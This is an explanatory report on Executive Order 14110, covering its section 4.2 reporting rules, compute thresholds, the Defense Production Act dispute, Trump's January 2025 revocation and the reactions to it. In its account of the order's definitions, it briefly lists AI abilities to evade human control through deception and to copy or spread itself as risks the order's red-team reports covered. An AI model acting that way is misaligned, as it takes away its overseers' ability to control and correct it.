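# Trump's revocation of Biden's AI Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025

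## What Executive Order 14110 required, and how much of it was operating by January 2025

Executive Order 14110 was US President Joe Biden's main order on artificial intelligence. Biden signed it on October 30, 2023, and President Donald Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term. While it was in force, the US government used it to demand information from developers of the most powerful AI models about their training plans, security and safety test results.

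An executive order is a president's written instruction to the executive branch, and a later president can cancel it without Congress. It can bind private companies only where the Constitution or an act of Congress already gives the president that power. *The AI Executive Order*, a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, raised this limit in November 2023, within weeks of the signing.

Most of Biden's order applied to federal agencies rather than companies. *Executive Order 14110* (2023) opens with eight principles, covering safety, innovation and competition, workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and international leadership. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission and an opponent of the order, analyzed it for a House subcommittee in *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*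 (2024). He found that it ran just under 20,000 words, making it the third-longest executive order on record, and counted 136 deliverables, including 17 reports, 32 guidance documents and 11 proposed regulations.

Section 4.2, by contrast, directed the Secretary of Commerce to impose duties on private companies within 90 days. It cited the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the president steer private industry and demand information from it for national defense.

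### What companies had to report

The reporting duty applied to companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "potential dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a general-purpose model trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The model also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety. The order's examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model with such abilities counted even if safeguards blocked dangerous requests.

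Such a company had to tell the government about any ongoing or planned training, including the physical and cybersecurity protections around it. It also had to report who owned and possessed the model's weights, the parameters set by training, and how it was protecting them, since anyone who copies the weights has the model. Finally, it had to report the results of red-team testing, meaning structured attempts to find a model's dangerous abilities and weaknesses, and what it had done to fix the problems. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce agency, was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any red-teaming they had done on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy or spread itself.

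The order also required anyone, including individuals, who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and computing power.

None of this required a company to run tests or wait for approval. Companies had to report test results only if they had any. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) likewise argues that the section mandated neither red-teaming nor security measures, but that having to report on them strongly pushed companies to do both, because an empty report would look irresponsible. This distinction is easy to miss, and even the paper's own introduction lists red-teaming and securing the weights among the order's requirements. A letter from 20 state attorneys general, quoted by Chilson, also described a duty "to conduct various tests".

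Section 4.2 required developers to report to the government "on an ongoing basis" and did not mention release, though the press and others often describe it as requiring reports before a model is released. The National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing*, a critical piece from an advocacy group, described standards to make AI tools safe "before public release". The nearest the order came to such a requirement was a sentence in its statement of principles that called for ways to test AI systems "before they are put to use" but imposed no duty on anyone. Because companies had to report planned training, the government would usually have heard of a big model before the public did, but section 4.2 did not stop a developer from releasing a model first and sending in the test results afterwards. Government testing before release began in 2024 through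 voluntary agreements between two developers and the US AI Safety Institute, a new body inside the Commerce Department.

### The thresholds, with a worked example

The order left it to the Secretary of Commerce to define which models and clusters were large enough to report. Until then, interim thresholds applied:

- for a model, more than 10^26 operations of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training;
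- for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences, more than 10^23 operations;
- for a cluster, a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, in machines sited in one data center and linked by networking faster than 100 gigabits per second.

Heim and Koessler concede that compute is an imperfect proxy for danger, but a developer can estimate it before training starts, which no one can do for a model's abilities. The usual rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. Running the token through the model takes two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four.

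Training a model with 10^12 parameters on 2 × 10^13 tokens of text would take 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 operations, so the developer would have had to report it. With 1.6 × 10^13 tokens, the same model would take 9.6 × 10^25 operations, just under the 10^26 threshold. Morrison Foerster gave a figure of 3.14 × 10^23 operations for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which is about 1/318 of the threshold. The same amount of computation spent mainly on biological sequences would have been about three times the biological threshold.

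The number of chips in a covered cluster depended on the chip and how its speed was measured. Morrison Foerster estimated about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, at 1,979 trillion operations per second each. That speed assumes sparsity, a feature that skips some of the zeros in a calculation and doubles the advertised figure. Without it, an H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second at the same 16-bit precision, and the cluster needs roughly 100,000 chips. With the older A100, at 312 trillion, it needs about 320,000. Data Center Dynamics' *Biden AI executive order says companies will have to report large compute* noted that the order also did not specify a precision, and chips run faster when they handle shorter numbers.

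A developer could train a covered model on a cluster well below the cluster threshold. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) estimated that 10^26 operations would take around 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34 percent of their theoretical speed. If that theoretical speed is 990 trillion operations per second per chip, the same assumptions give closer to 38,000 H100s. The developer would have had to report the model, but the cluster's owner might have had nothing to report.

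### The 2024 survey and the proposed rule

On January 26, 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce agency in charge of the collection, sent a survey to the companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. Companies had to answer it, although MeriTalk, a trade outlet, called it a pilot. The White House announced that month that Commerce was already using its DPA powers to require reports. Mondaq's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* observed that it became apparent that this had meant a survey only when BIS published a proposed rule in September.

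In October 2024 the US Department of Commerce's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) stated that developers had notified the department of their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models and the large computing clusters they possessed. The release gives no company names or numbers, and the Defense Production Act makes such submissions confidential, so there is no public record of how complete the developers' reports were.

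The survey was a single round of questions. To make the reporting "ongoing", BIS needed a regulation, and it published a draft in the Federal Register (2024) on September 11, with comments due a month later. Under the draft, a US company, organization or individual would email BIS each quarter if it was conducting a training run above 10^26 operations or acquiring a covered cluster, or planned to within six months. BIS would reply with detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. It would then have 14 days to fix any incomplete answers and seven days to answer follow-up questions. A company with nothing further to report would have to confirm that for seven quarters in a row before it could stop reporting.

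The draft also changed the order's criteria for computing clusters. It raised the networking speed to 300 gigabits per second, dropped the condition that the machines sit in one data center, and specified that the 10^20 figure meant speed without sparsity, which settled the H100 count at about 100,000. It left biological models to a separate survey. Beyond the topics the order listed, the draft would let BIS ask for any other information about a model's safety and reliability, or about risks to national security.

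BIS thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology firms, and estimated that compliance would take them 5,000 hours a year in total. With 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, which looks like a light burden for firms of this size. BIS had not finalized the rule when Trump took office, so no company ever had to meet the quarterly requirement under Biden.

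### The separate proposal for cloud providers

Section 4.2 also covered foreign developers who rent American computing power. This part rested on a different legal basis, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and a national emergency over malicious cyber activity that President Barack Obama had declared in 2015. The order required Commerce to propose regulations under which US cloud providers would report the identity of any foreign customer who used their services to train a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity, along with the existence of the training run. Under the interim test, this meant a model trained with more than 10^26 operations on a cluster that met the cluster threshold above. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to verify their customers' identities and report the same information to the US provider.

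Commerce proposed such rules in early 2024. According to Heim and colleagues, they went beyond large training runs and would have required providers to verify the identity of every foreign customer, which drew criticism over privacy, competitiveness and whether it would stop cyberattacks. The rules would have let the government order a provider to restrict a foreign account, or a whole jurisdiction, with a demonstrated pattern of malicious use, but not to stop a customer from training a model that might be misused later. They did not cover American customers, so the government had no independent check on what domestic developers reported about themselves. This proposal, too, was still a draft in January 2025.

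### Which models had crossed 10^26 operations

Probably no publicly available model exceeded the order's main reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. According to Morrison Foerster, a Biden administration official explained at the order's launch that the threshold would not cover current models but would likely cover the next generation. Heim and Koessler found no model officially reported above 10^26 as of July 2024, though one biological model was estimated to exceed the lower threshold for such models. In September, BIS wrote that the main threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use".

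The best public data come from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the training compute of notable models. Its paper *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) names Grok-3 as the first model in its data above 10^26. Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok-3 in February 2025, a few weeks after the revocation. Epoch AI's model list puts Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26. The highest estimate for any earlier model is 5.0 × 10^25, for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B are both at 3.8 × 10^25.

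These figures are uncertain because developers had mostly stopped publishing the details. Where Epoch AI infers compute from benchmark scores, its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Gemini 1.0 Ultra's figure rests partly on that method, and an underestimate of that size would put the model over the threshold. The list has no figure for OpenAI's o1 or the video models Sora and Veo 2.

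The official record leaves unclear whose red-team results Commerce had received if no model had crossed the threshold by October 2024. Companies may have submitted results for smaller models or for models they had not released. The duty covered planned and ongoing training, so it could apply long before a model reached the public. Grok-3, for example, was released in February 2025, and a model of that size was very likely in training, or even finished, while the order was still in force.

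### Did the Defense Production Act reach this far?

Critics attacked the legal basis of section 4.2 from the start. Chilson argued that the DPA exists to get the government the goods it needs for defense. Title I gives government contracts priority in production, and Title III pays to expand capacity. Section 4.2 instead demanded confidential documents from companies that might have no government contract, about products meant for ordinary customers. Chilson added that the DPA is an emergency power, that there was no emergency, and that "ongoing" duties have no end date. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, made the same complaint in Politico's *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden’s AI order* (2024). At a US House of Representatives hearing, a member from South Carolina called the reporting regime executive overreach and "quite frankly, illegal", citing the letter from the 20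 attorneys general.

The part about emergencies is weaker. The Act's declared purpose includes meeting defense requirements in peacetime, as shown by a passage that another critic, Mehra (2025), quotes in *Executive Orders on AI*. BIS also relied on section 705, in Title VII, rather than on the powers over contracts or production. Section 705 lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" where necessary or appropriate to administer the Act, and it expressly includes studies of whether US industry can support the national defense. BIS already used this power to survey other industries. Lawfare, a legal publication, has since stressed that this authority is very different from the power to compel production in Title I.

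BIS then had to connect AI safety reports to defense supply. In its September proposal, it said that makers of military equipment, signals intelligence devices and cybersecurity software already build AI into their products. To keep these manufacturers competitive, BIS argued, the government must know who is developing the most capable models and whether it needs to stimulate more development. It must also know whether the models are reliable, because a failure in a weapon can kill, and whether they are secure, because an enemy could disable or manipulate them. Finally, BIS said the government must know about the models' dangerous abilities so that the defense industry can prepare for adversaries who use them.

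Mehra replies that the words "enforcement or administration" let the government collect information only to support one of the Act's purposes. There must be a clear link between the two, as a federal appeals court required of a different presidential order in *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*. Mehra adds that AI was not in short supply and that the order's concerns included fraud, bias and lost jobs. That last point is weaker than it looks because the passages Mehra quotes come from the order's opening sections, while section 4.2 itself refers to national defense and critical infrastructure. Mehra also accepts that a president could use the DPA to make developers disclose security vulnerabilities if the aim were to guard against foreign adversaries.

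The disagreement was narrower than the rhetoric suggested. BIS had a reasonable case for asking who was building large models and clusters and how well they protected them. Its case was weaker for requesting test results on matters such as a consumer chatbot's ability to copy itself, where the link to defense production depends on several assumptions. Legal analysts outside government also disagreed. A Lawfare piece argued that governing frontier models through Title VII of the DPA conflicted with the marginal role intended for that title. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale et al., 2024) listed the DPA among the most promising existing powers, but held that a robust oversight regime would almost certainly need new legislation. No court ruled on the question before Trump revoked the order.

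### The order's other tasks

Agencies had done most of the rest on time, by the administration's own count. In a first-anniversary fact sheet in October 2024, the White House said they had completed more than one hundred actions, including everything due in the first year. The Commerce Department's anniversary list includes voluntary guidance on managing the risks of generative AI and dual-use foundation models, a report on models whose weights anyone can download, a report on labeling AI-generated content, guidance on patents for AI-assisted inventions, and a plan for US work on international AI standards. The Office of Management and Budget had also issued memoranda on how federal agencies should use and buy AI.

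A hundred is a high rate of completion compared with Chilson's 136 deliverables. But many of these were reports and voluntary guidance, and completing a task did not always put a rule into effect. The order had asked Commerce only to propose the cloud regulations, so publishing a draft completed the task, and in January 2025 cloud providers still did not have to report training runs by foreign customers.

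## The revocation of January 20, 2025: what lapsed and what stayed in force

Less than five weeks after Biden signed the order, Trump was already promising to cancel it. He held a campaign rally in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, on December 2, 2023 (Barton, 2023, *Trump jump-starts Iowa caucus turnout effort, blasts Biden in Cedar Rapids*). According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump vows to cancel Biden executive order on AI*, he said "I will cancel Biden's artificial intelligence executive order" and promised to ban the use of AI to censor Americans' speech, both on "day one". He also claimed that Biden's homeland security secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, had used AI to censor political speech.

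The Republican Party (2024) promised in its July 8 platform to "repeal Joe Biden's dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation" and said the order imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas on the development of this technology". The promise appeared under a heading about innovation that also covered cryptocurrency and space. In the order's place, the party supported AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". The passage gave no further detail, and the Trump campaign did not reply when the Associated Press asked for more (Fortune, 2024).

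The speech complaint is hard to match to the text of Biden's order, which sought standards for watermarking AI-generated content and told agencies to guard against discrimination. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety* pointed out that the order did not restrict free speech.

Trump's supporters in the technology industry objected instead to the government's scrutiny of the most powerful models. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who sits on Meta's board, worried on a podcast that the US would "deliberately hamstring ourselves through onerous regulations" while China pressed ahead. On the same podcast, his business partner, Ben Horowitz, read the platform's promise aloud, approved of it, and said the two had discussed the proposals with Trump over dinner. Trump's running mate, JD Vance, told a Senate hearing that month that some attempts at preemptive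 regulation would entrench the big technology companies.

By then, the order had imposed only one survey on developers, so "onerous" is a strong word for it. BIS expected its quarterly reporting rule to reach only large companies, which would have left little direct burden on newcomers. The critics' case is stronger if they meant that reporting would lead to heavier rules later, but the order itself did not go beyond reporting.

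Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued in the institute's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters* that the White House should not have tried to make AI law "by executive decree". Issuing the policy as an executive order also made it easy to undo. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) gives the example of a notice telling federal contractors' workers that they did not have to join a union. George H. W. Bush required the notice in 1992, and each of the next three presidents reversed his predecessor's policy.

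### What Trump signed

Trump kept the promise within hours of taking office. The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions", revoked 67 of Biden's executive orders and 11 presidential memoranda. The AI order is item (ggg) on the list.

The revoking order mentions AI only in the line that lists the AI order's number, date and title. In the statement of purpose, Trump attacked diversity programs, open borders and "climate extremism". He also complained about overburdening businesses with regulation, but only in the sentence on climate. He had given his reasons for revoking the AI order earlier, during the campaign.

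Trump did not replace Order 14110 that day. He also gave agencies no instructions about AI. He did not tell BIS to stop collecting information, withdraw its proposed rule or destroy the answers it already had. The only immediate instruction to agency heads, in section 3(a) of the revoking order, was to stop implementing diversity programs. The Congressional Research Service had observed that a new president can sign orders this quickly only if aides draft them beforehand, often without the agency experts who would normally help. This may partly explain the lack of detail.

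Biden's AI order ended on January 20. The Federal Register published the revoking order on January 28, but publication does not delay an executive order's effect.

Three other provisions determined what would happen to the work already done under it:

- In section 3(b), Trump told the directors of the Domestic Policy Council and the National Economic Council, two White House offices, to review everything the government had done under the 78 revoked documents and to "rescind, replace, or amend such actions as appropriate". They had 45 days, until March 6, to propose further revocations and replacements. This instruction would make little sense if revoking an order automatically cancelled everything done under it.
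- In section 3(c), he told the national security adviser to review every national security memorandum of the Biden years and recommend which to rescind, also within 45 days. These included National Security Memorandum 25 of October 24, 2024, on the use of AI by defense and intelligence agencies. It was not among the 78, so it stayed in force during the review.
- Section 4 preserves "the authority granted by law to an executive department or agency". This is standard wording, and Biden's own cybersecurity order has the same clause. It is no evidence that Trump wanted Commerce to keep using its powers over AI developers, but it does mean that the revocation did not take those powers away.

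On January 23, Trump used Executive Order 14179 to give a different group of advisers the review of actions taken under Order 14110. The Federal Register (2025) published the new order on January 31.

### What revocation does to work done under an order

Revoking an executive order ends the president's instruction from that day on but does not undo what officials did while it was in force. How easily a new president can reverse those actions depends on their legal form. The Federation of American Scientists' *What Can President Trump “Undo”?* takes this point from Congressional Research Service papers on Trump's first transition.

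The revocation had little direct effect on finished reports and voluntary guidance, which needed nothing more from the president. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order* argued that agencies had essentially completed the order's tasks, so its repeal "had little substantive impact". That is fair for the one-time tasks but less convincing for section 4.2, which called for continuing reports and depended on regulations that Commerce had not finished.

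A direct instruction in an executive order lapses as soon as the order is revoked. From January 20, the Secretary of Commerce no longer had to require reports from developers and owners of computing clusters. The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model and its interim thresholds lapsed too. The Associated Press report in The Philadelphia Inquirer described the companies' duty to share information as still in effect until that Monday. Strictly speaking, the order had directed Commerce to require the information, and Commerce's only binding demand on developers under that direction was the 2024 survey.

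After the revocation, Commerce could still survey AI developers but no longer had to. Section 705 of the DPA was still law, and Barack Obama's *Executive Order 13603* (2012) had delegated the president's powers under that part of the Act to the heads of agencies carrying it out. The same order directed Commerce to study whether American industry could support the national defense, and Commerce had passed its authority down to BIS. Trump revoked only Biden's orders, so all of this remained in force, and BIS could in principle have sent developers a new survey on January 21.

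One weakness was that Obama's order expressly delegated subpoena power for contract priorities, production programs and a report on defense trade, but did not mention industry studies. If a developer had refused to answer, Commerce might have had to argue that it could use a subpoena. The older dispute over whether the DPA covered AI safety testing at all was also unresolved.

The government kept the information that developers had given it in response to the survey that the Bureau of Industry and Security sent in January 2024. The Defense Production Act's confidentiality rules continued to protect that information because they come from Congress. Without another survey, the answers would go out of date as companies started new training runs.

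The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule was only a proposal and bound nobody, so the revocation lifted no burden from companies in this case. It did remove part of the case for finishing the rule. The Federal Register draft cited both Biden's instruction and BIS's delegated power under the Defense Production Act (DPA), and the law firm Steptoe described the draft as resting principally on both. After the revocation, only the DPA authority remained. Trump's order did not withdraw the draft, which would have taken a separate step by the Commerce Department.

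In a separate action that day, Trump froze federal rulemaking until his appointees could review it. The freeze paused both the quarterly reporting rule and the proposal for cloud providers, according to *Trump’s Week One Actions on AI, What’s Affected, and What Comes Next?*, an explainer from the AI policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation.

More of the cloud proposal's legal basis survived. The proposal depended on emergency economic powers, which a president can use only while a national emergency is in effect. In the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), a letter to House Speaker Mike Johnson dated March 17, Trump reported that he had revoked Biden's AI order but that the cyber emergency Obama declared in 2015 "remains in effect". Trump had used that emergency himself on January 19, 2021, the day before his first term ended, when he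 signed Executive Order 13984 to address foreign hackers' use of rented American computing. In that order, he called for rules on verifying foreign customers' identities. The duty to report foreign customers' large training runs came from Biden's order, so this was the part of the proposal that lost its presidential mandate. In the 2025 letter, Trump did not mention cloud providers or commit Commerce to any action.

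A final memorandum remains in force until the president or the office that issued it cancels or replaces it. OMB had issued two under Biden's order, and both still applied on January 21, though the review in section 3(b) covered them. The March 2024 memorandum told agencies how to evaluate, monitor and reduce the risks of the AI they used, and placed restrictions on systems that could affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had already published plans for complying with it. The October 2024 memorandum covered buying AI.

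Final regulations are even harder to undo. Agencies issue them under acts of Congress and generally must repeat the rulemaking process to repeal them, so revoking a presidential order that encouraged a regulation does not repeal the regulation.

The US AI Safety Institute survived the revocation because Biden's order had not created it. Americans for Responsible Innovation explains that Commerce set it up inside NIST using authority the department already had. People often treat the institute as a product of the order because the administration announced it a day or so later. The revocation did end the order the institute had helped to carry out, and the Secretary of Commerce could change or close the institute.

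The National AI Research Resource pilot was more vulnerable to the revocation. This National Science Foundation program gives researchers computing power, data and models, and Biden's order had called for it directly. It was due to run until January 2026. Americans for Responsible Innovation expected existing projects to continue but thought the pilot might not accept new ones.

### Two Biden orders that Trump left alone

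Biden signed two more orders dealing with AI in his last week, and neither is on Trump's list of revoked orders. Their late signing alone does not explain this, because the list includes an order on hiring former AmeriCorps members that Biden signed on January 16.

*Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), which Biden issued on January 14 as Executive Order 14141, told the Defense and Energy departments each to find at least three sites on federal land for data centers by February 28, if possible. Private companies would lease the sites and have data centers for frontier models operating there by the end of 2027. The companies had to pay for the infrastructure, and new clean power had to match the data centers' electricity demand. The order mentions Executive Order 14110 once, as an earlier statement of support for small developers,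 so none of its provisions depended on Executive Order 14110 staying in force.

Reporters asked Trump about this order on January 21. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, he did not seem familiar with it but said he would not rescind it. "I'd like to see federal lands opened up for data centers," he said. *Trump has tossed a lot of Biden policies* (Shivaram, 2025) also reported that remark. His apparent unfamiliarity with the order makes it doubtful that he had personally decided to leave it in force the day before.

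Biden's Executive Order 14144, of January 16, was mainly about cybersecurity. It set up research on using AI to defend computer systems and on designing AI systems securely. It also told agencies to track and share information about vulnerabilities in AI software, and widened the sanctions available under the 2015 cyber emergency (Federal Register, 2025). These duties fell on the government and did not replace the reports from developers. Trump amended the order in June 2025 instead of revoking it.

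The table gives the legal position at the end of January 20, before Executive Order 14179.

| Item | Position | What it still rested on |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to collect developers' reports | Lapsed | Nothing, though Commerce kept its DPA power to ask |
| Answers to the 2024 survey | Kept by the government | DPA, including its confidentiality rules |
| Proposed quarterly reporting rule | Frozen, not withdrawn | DPA power delegated by Executive Order 13603 |
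| Proposed rules for cloud providers | Frozen, not withdrawn | 2015 cyber emergency and Executive Order 13984 |
| OMB memoranda on using and buying AI | In force, under review | OMB's own decision to issue them |
| National Security Memorandum 25 | In force, under review | The memorandum itself |
| US AI Safety Institute | Operating | Commerce's existing authority |
| National AI Research Resource pilot | Operating | National Science Foundation's management |
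| Executive Orders 14141 and 14144 | In force | The orders themselves |

### What was still uncertain

Lawyers writing that week mostly agreed on what Trump had revoked, but not on what agencies should do next. The law firm Wiley wrote in *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration’s AI EO* (2025) that the fate of many of the order's projects was uncertain, and advised clients to watch for changes to the OMB memoranda. Lawyers at Hunton Andrews Kurth wrote in the National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order’s Revocation Remains Uncertain* that it was unclear whether agencies and companies should stop work they had begun because of the order, or whether some already had.

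They also asked whether the revocation would affect final rules that drew on the order, such as Commerce's new limits on exporting AI chips and a health department rule on the transparency of algorithms. The revocation did not cancel either rule. Keeping them was a policy choice for the new administration, and nobody outside it knew what it would choose.

The AI Safety Institute had about 30 employees in Washington and San Francisco, and Bloomberg Law's *Role of AI Safety Institute Uncertain After Trump Repeals EO* (2025) reported on January 21 that the institute's future was in doubt. Jenner & Block's *White House Executive Order Seeks to Strengthen Federal Cybersecurity* said it was unclear whether Trump would keep Biden's cybersecurity order. The Conference Board, a business research group, did not know whether a new AI order was coming.

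In practice, work may have stopped sooner than the law required. Eric Gastfriend, executive director of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said that week that agencies had already frozen work on Biden's AI policies after the revocation (Fortune, 2025). This is one outside group's account, and Gastfriend did not name the agencies. According to the group, career officials usually respond to a revocation this way, taking on nothing new, waiting for the review, and returning to normal work only once the new administration has approved it.

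## How industry, civil society and AI safety organizations reacted

### Burdens on innovation and competition with China

Trump revoked the AI order on January 20 without saying what was wrong with it. Three days later, when he signed Executive Order 14179, the administration said Biden's order had placed "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" on companies, which would stifle innovation and threaten American leadership. O'Brien and Parvini (2025), in *Trump signs executive order to cull Biden AI policies*, pointed out that the new order did not name the existing policies that were supposedly holding AI back.

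Trade and advocacy groups on the right made the same case. NetChoice, a trade association, praised Trump for ending Biden's AI "red tape wishlist". The word "wishlist" is fair because the quarterly reporting rule was still a draft. According to The Washington Times (2025), Americans for Prosperity, a conservative advocacy group, called the order government overreach and welcomed limits on presidential emergency powers, the same issue as in the Defense Production Act dispute. The newspaper also quoted Bob Gourley, a former chief technology officer of the Defense Intelligence Agency, who blamed the order on "AI doomers & decels" (people who want to slow AI down) and argued that solving AI's problems mostly takes faster innovation.

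The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz objected to using compute thresholds to regulate AI development and wanted rules aimed at harmful uses instead, Axios (2025) reported on January 21. It thought thresholds would make it hard for small companies to compete with large platforms. *Trump's Big, Bold AI Gamble* (2025), a post from the conservative American Enterprise Institute, likewise warned of regulatory capture, where established firms turn the rules to their own advantage. The objection was weak in January 2025, when only the largest developers were near the reporting threshold. It is stronger for later years, because a fixed threshold covers more developers as computing gets cheaper.

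Daniel Cochrane of the Heritage Foundation, another conservative think tank, worried about censorship. In *Trump reestablishes AI Wild West with executive order* (Washington Examiner, 2025), Cochrane argued that agencies had gained closed-door access to the most powerful models and could press developers to "fix" them before release. Cochrane's example was Google's Gemini, which had produced images of black Nazis. The argument doesn't fit the reporting duty well, because bias was not among the interim test topics and Commerce received reports rather than access to the models. Access came only through the voluntary testing agreements, which OpenAI and Anthropic had signed. Cochrane's general worry about private pressure is harder to dismiss, because the reports were confidential and outsiders could not see what officials did with them.

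The argument about China got a boost on the day of the revocation, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model it described as "on par" with OpenAI's technology. The release showed strong competition, but it is poor evidence that Biden's order had slowed American developers. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025) replied on January 31 that there was no evidence that basic transparency and reporting had stifled AI. However, one survey and a draft rule could hardly have produced much evidence either way.

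Alexandr Wang, who ran Scale AI, a company that prepares training data for AI developers, was more guarded. He told the Associated Press that Biden's order was too long but would not say which part of it had done harm, and added that there were "certainly some parts of it that we strongly agree with" (interview carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer). In a letter to Trump and congressional leaders on January 21, he wrote that frontier models should undergo testing. He also wanted the White House to have agencies determine where existing regulations applied and where new ones were needed.

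Some supporters of the revocation wanted further changes. On January 21, the technology publication Pirate Wires (2025) listed three more priorities: cutting partnerships with foreign regulators, removing diversity requirements from procurement standards, and ending Biden-era grants for AI policy.

### What the largest developers said

The major AI companies said very little in public about the revocation. Microsoft and Nvidia declined to comment for the Washington Examiner's *Trump cuts Biden AI order in sign of lighter regulatory touch*. The reports on the revocation by the Associated Press, Axios, Bloomberg and the Washington Examiner quote no statement on it from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. Google, Meta and Amazon belong to NetChoice, a trade association that praised the revocation, according to Quartz, but its praise is weak evidence of what any one member thought.

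The technology industry's record is more mixed than the Washington Examiner suggested when it wrote that the industry had "always opposed" Biden's attempts to control it. In 2023, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all made public commitments that welcomed outside oversight. Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon later joined a coalition of more than 45 organizations that asked Congress to establish the AI Safety Institute in law, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, which helped lead the coalition. Their support for a voluntary testing body does not show what they thought of the compulsory reports under section 4.2.

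AI companies that needed the new administration's help also had little to gain from defending Biden's order, even if they agreed with it. On January 21, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, joined Trump at the White House to announce Stargate, a data center venture that planned to invest up to $500 billion. Trump promised to use emergency declarations to speed up its power supply.

### Was the revocation mainly symbolic?

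Alexandra Reeve Givens, chief executive of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights nonprofit, told the Associated Press that "the executive order's work is completed, whether or not it's rescinded." Agencies had written their reports and recommendations, and anyone could keep using them.

The law firm Mintz called the revocation "to some degree a symbolic first move" in *President Trump Starts First Week with AI Executive Orders and Investments* (2025) and counted more than 60 existing studies, reports, guidance documents and agency councils. Shaundra Watson of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that such items would probably stay in place unless agencies replaced them.

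Givens also argued that Biden had built on Trump's own policies. Trump signed two AI orders in his first term. The first, in 2019, told agencies to prioritize AI research and development and was still in effect in January 2025. The second, in December 2020, set principles for safe and trustworthy use of AI by the government. Cameron Kerry of the Brookings Institution similarly told IAPP that both presidents had wanted agencies to plan for AI that was trustworthy, safe and protective of privacy and individual rights. In MacKenzie's January 20 press release, *Trump Repeals Biden AI Executive Order*, Eric Gastfriend of Americans for Responsible Innovation said Trump could build on a foundation that dated back to his own first AI order.

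The comparison with Trump's first-term orders holds for research and for the government's own use of AI, but not for section 4.2. Those orders concerned the work of federal agencies, whereas section 4.2 was aimed at private developers.

Axios (2025) reported on January 21 that agencies had already carried out much of the order, but that the requirement to share safety test results was gone. That requirement had been ongoing, since each new model called for new reports. Lydia Clougherty Jones, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, said in Tech Brew's *What to know about Trump's early AI moves* (2025) that companies would also no longer have to give notice of acquiring large computing clusters.

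The revocation could reasonably be called "symbolic" for the reports and guidance, but not for section 4.2. Even there, the immediate loss was modest, since Commerce had conducted only one survey. Still, the timing mattered because Grok-3 was only weeks from release.

### Rights, bias and consumer protection

Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy who had helped craft Biden's approach to AI, became the most widely quoted critic of the revocation. In a January 20 statement from the Center for American Progress, *CAP’s Alondra Nelson Condemns Dangerous Repeal of AI Executive Order*, she called the move "payback to Silicon Valley billionaires" and objected that there was "no thoughtful replacement". She said it would leave the public unprotected and therefore unable to benefit from AI. She told the Associated Press that Americans distrust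 AI more than people in most developed countries do, and that they will not adopt the tools businesses are building unless someone addresses their concerns about privacy, civil rights and safety.

EPIC called the removal of safeguards "irresponsible" and said it would worsen harms that existing AI was already causing to individuals and communities. Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, called the revocation a "giant handout" to Trump's friends in technology in an undated press statement, *Trump Revokes Biden’s EO on AI, Increasing Risk to Americans*. He rejected the idea that regulation and innovation were opposed, saying that smart rules and public investment produce better AI.

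These criticisms were partly premature. The strongest protections for individuals were in the OMB memoranda, which required agencies to show that their AI tools were not harming the public or stop using them. The memoranda addressed problems such as face recognition that had led to wrongful arrests of Black men. Neither the revocation nor Executive Order 14179 cancelled the memoranda, though the latter gave OMB 60 days to revise them. Nelson also objected to the loss of transparency about developers' safety tests, but developers had given those results to the Commerce Department in confidence, so the public had never seen them.

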